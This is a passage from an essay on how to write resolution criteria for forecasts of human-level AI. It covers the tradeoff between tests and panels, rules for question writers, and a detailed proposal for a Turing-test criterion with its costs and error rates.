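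Tests let anyone check the verdict. When the State of AI Report graded its ImageNet forecast a hit, anyone could compare the two published numbers with the two thresholds and see that it was a miss. Nobody can check Bostrom's verdict this way, or the verdict of a panel that gives no reasons. Being able to check matters most when the people involved don't trust each other, as with OpenAI and Microsoft, or when the resolver has a stake in the outcome. It also matters to forecasters, who otherwise have to guess how an arbiter will rule. Gil mentions a bet on cultured meat whose arbiter wasn't sure of the ruling even after making it.

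Tests can be manipulated, though. Gil also describes a Polymarket question about how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, not counting deleted tweets. Somebody tipped him a few hundred dollars on a live stream and offered more if he deleted tweets. He did, and at least one trader made $30,000. AI developers have far more money at stake, and they can legally train a model for a benchmark.

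The better way to resolve forecasts of human-level AI is a test, followed by a panel that can reject a pass only on grounds listed in advance. Suppose a human-level AI would have a 90% chance of passing the test and a less capable AI a 30% chance. Suppose also that the panel would reject 70% of the false passes and 10% of the true ones. If the initial probability that an AI is human-level is 50%, a pass raises it to 75%, and a pass that the panel upholds raises it to 90%. A negative result becomes slightly less informative with the panel, leaving a probability of 17% instead of 13%. The panel's error rates are invented, but adding a panel would make a positive result less reliable only if it rejected true passes more often than false ones.

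### Rules for writing a criterion

Most of the failures in the table suggest something that a question writer could have done.

- **Name a fallback for every source.** The question about the Loebner medal had none and ended as ambiguous. Metaculus advises writers to replace "When will the United States collapse?" with a question about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That is much clearer, but it works only if somebody still publishes the report in 2050.
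- **Give the version number.** This applies to benchmarks, task sets and the criteria themselves. If the platform edits a criterion, as Metaculus did with the MMLU item, it should open a new question.
- **Pay for the test in advance.** Nobody seems to have run the bet's test in 24 years. A session of three trials takes 126 paid hours for the judges and foils, which at $100 an hour comes to $12,600, less than the $20,000 at stake.
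- **State the AI's budget.** The limit should cover the whole test and say whose prices apply on which day. Without one, o3 both passed and failed at 85%.
- **Name one source for each number.** As *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) points out, AI leaderboards can disagree on the same day, so whoever picks the leaderboard afterwards picks the winner.
- **Limit the number of attempts.** A weak system with enough tries will eventually pass almost any test that involves luck.
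- **Archive the evidence.** Transcripts, prompts and scores should go to at least two public archives. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions depended on what a government web page had listed months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 could settle it properly only with saved copies of the page.
- **Say what happens if nobody runs the test.** "No" and "annulled" are both defensible, but forecasters need to know which it is.

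A good criterion should also cover partial success. *Best practices*, a guide to writing questions about AI, gives the example of a question that resolves yes if a journal article finds that speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. The question doesn't specify how it resolves if the article finds this only for some kinds of speech.

### A rewritten criterion

The Turing item in Metaculus's weak checklist, which refers to the defunct Loebner Prize, leaves open the format, the number of passes and who has to hold the test. A better version might read:

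- **Event:** An AI passes the test below in a session held in June 2028, June 2029 or June 2030.
- **Funding:** The question's sponsor deposits the full cost of all three sessions before forecasting opens. A named university runs them, and a second named university takes over if the first can't.
- **Games:** Each session has 100 games with 100 different judges. A judge questions one human and one AI by text for an hour in total, then says which is the human.
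- **Participants:** Judges must have used language models at work for a year and pass a short quiz on how they fail. Judges earn a bonus for a correct answer, and the humans earn one for convincing them.
- **The AI:** Anyone may enter a model with a prompt. If there are several entries, 20 practice games each decide which one competes. It may spend up to $20 a game at the developer's public prices on the day.
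- **Pass mark:** The judges choose the AI as the human in at least 40 of the 100 games.
- **Review:** Three named reviewers may cancel a game only for a technical failure or a broken rule, and must publish the reason. The university then replays the game.
- **Evidence:** The university publishes every transcript, prompt and verdict within 30 days and deposits copies in two archives.
- **No test:** If no session takes place by the end of 2030, the platform annuls the question. Otherwise the sessions that did take place decide it.

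The quiz and the bonus for judges follow the version of the test in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*.

Someone still has to choose the pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues couldn't recommend chance, 70% or the result of the man-woman game from their data alone. But the error rates are known for a mark that requires judges to be wrong in at least 40 of a session's 100 games. An AI that judges can't tell from a person passes 98% of the time. One that they catch in 70% of games has a 2% chance of passing a session, and a 6% chance of passing at least one of three. A Loebner final, with only four judges, was much less reliable.

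Annulment keeps doubts about the organisers out of the forecast, because forecasters can ignore the chance that no test takes place.

The judges of 2030 will know more about AI than those of 2028, so the standard could still rise. To measure this, the university could add 50 games a session against the same open-weight model from 2026, with the same prompt each time. If judges identified it as an AI in 60% of games in 2028 and 80% in 2030, they would probably have become better at the game. Fifty games would reveal only a change about that large. With these games included, a session needs 300 paid hours. At $50 an hour, that costs $15,000, plus the bonuses, the practice games and up to $3,000 for the AI.
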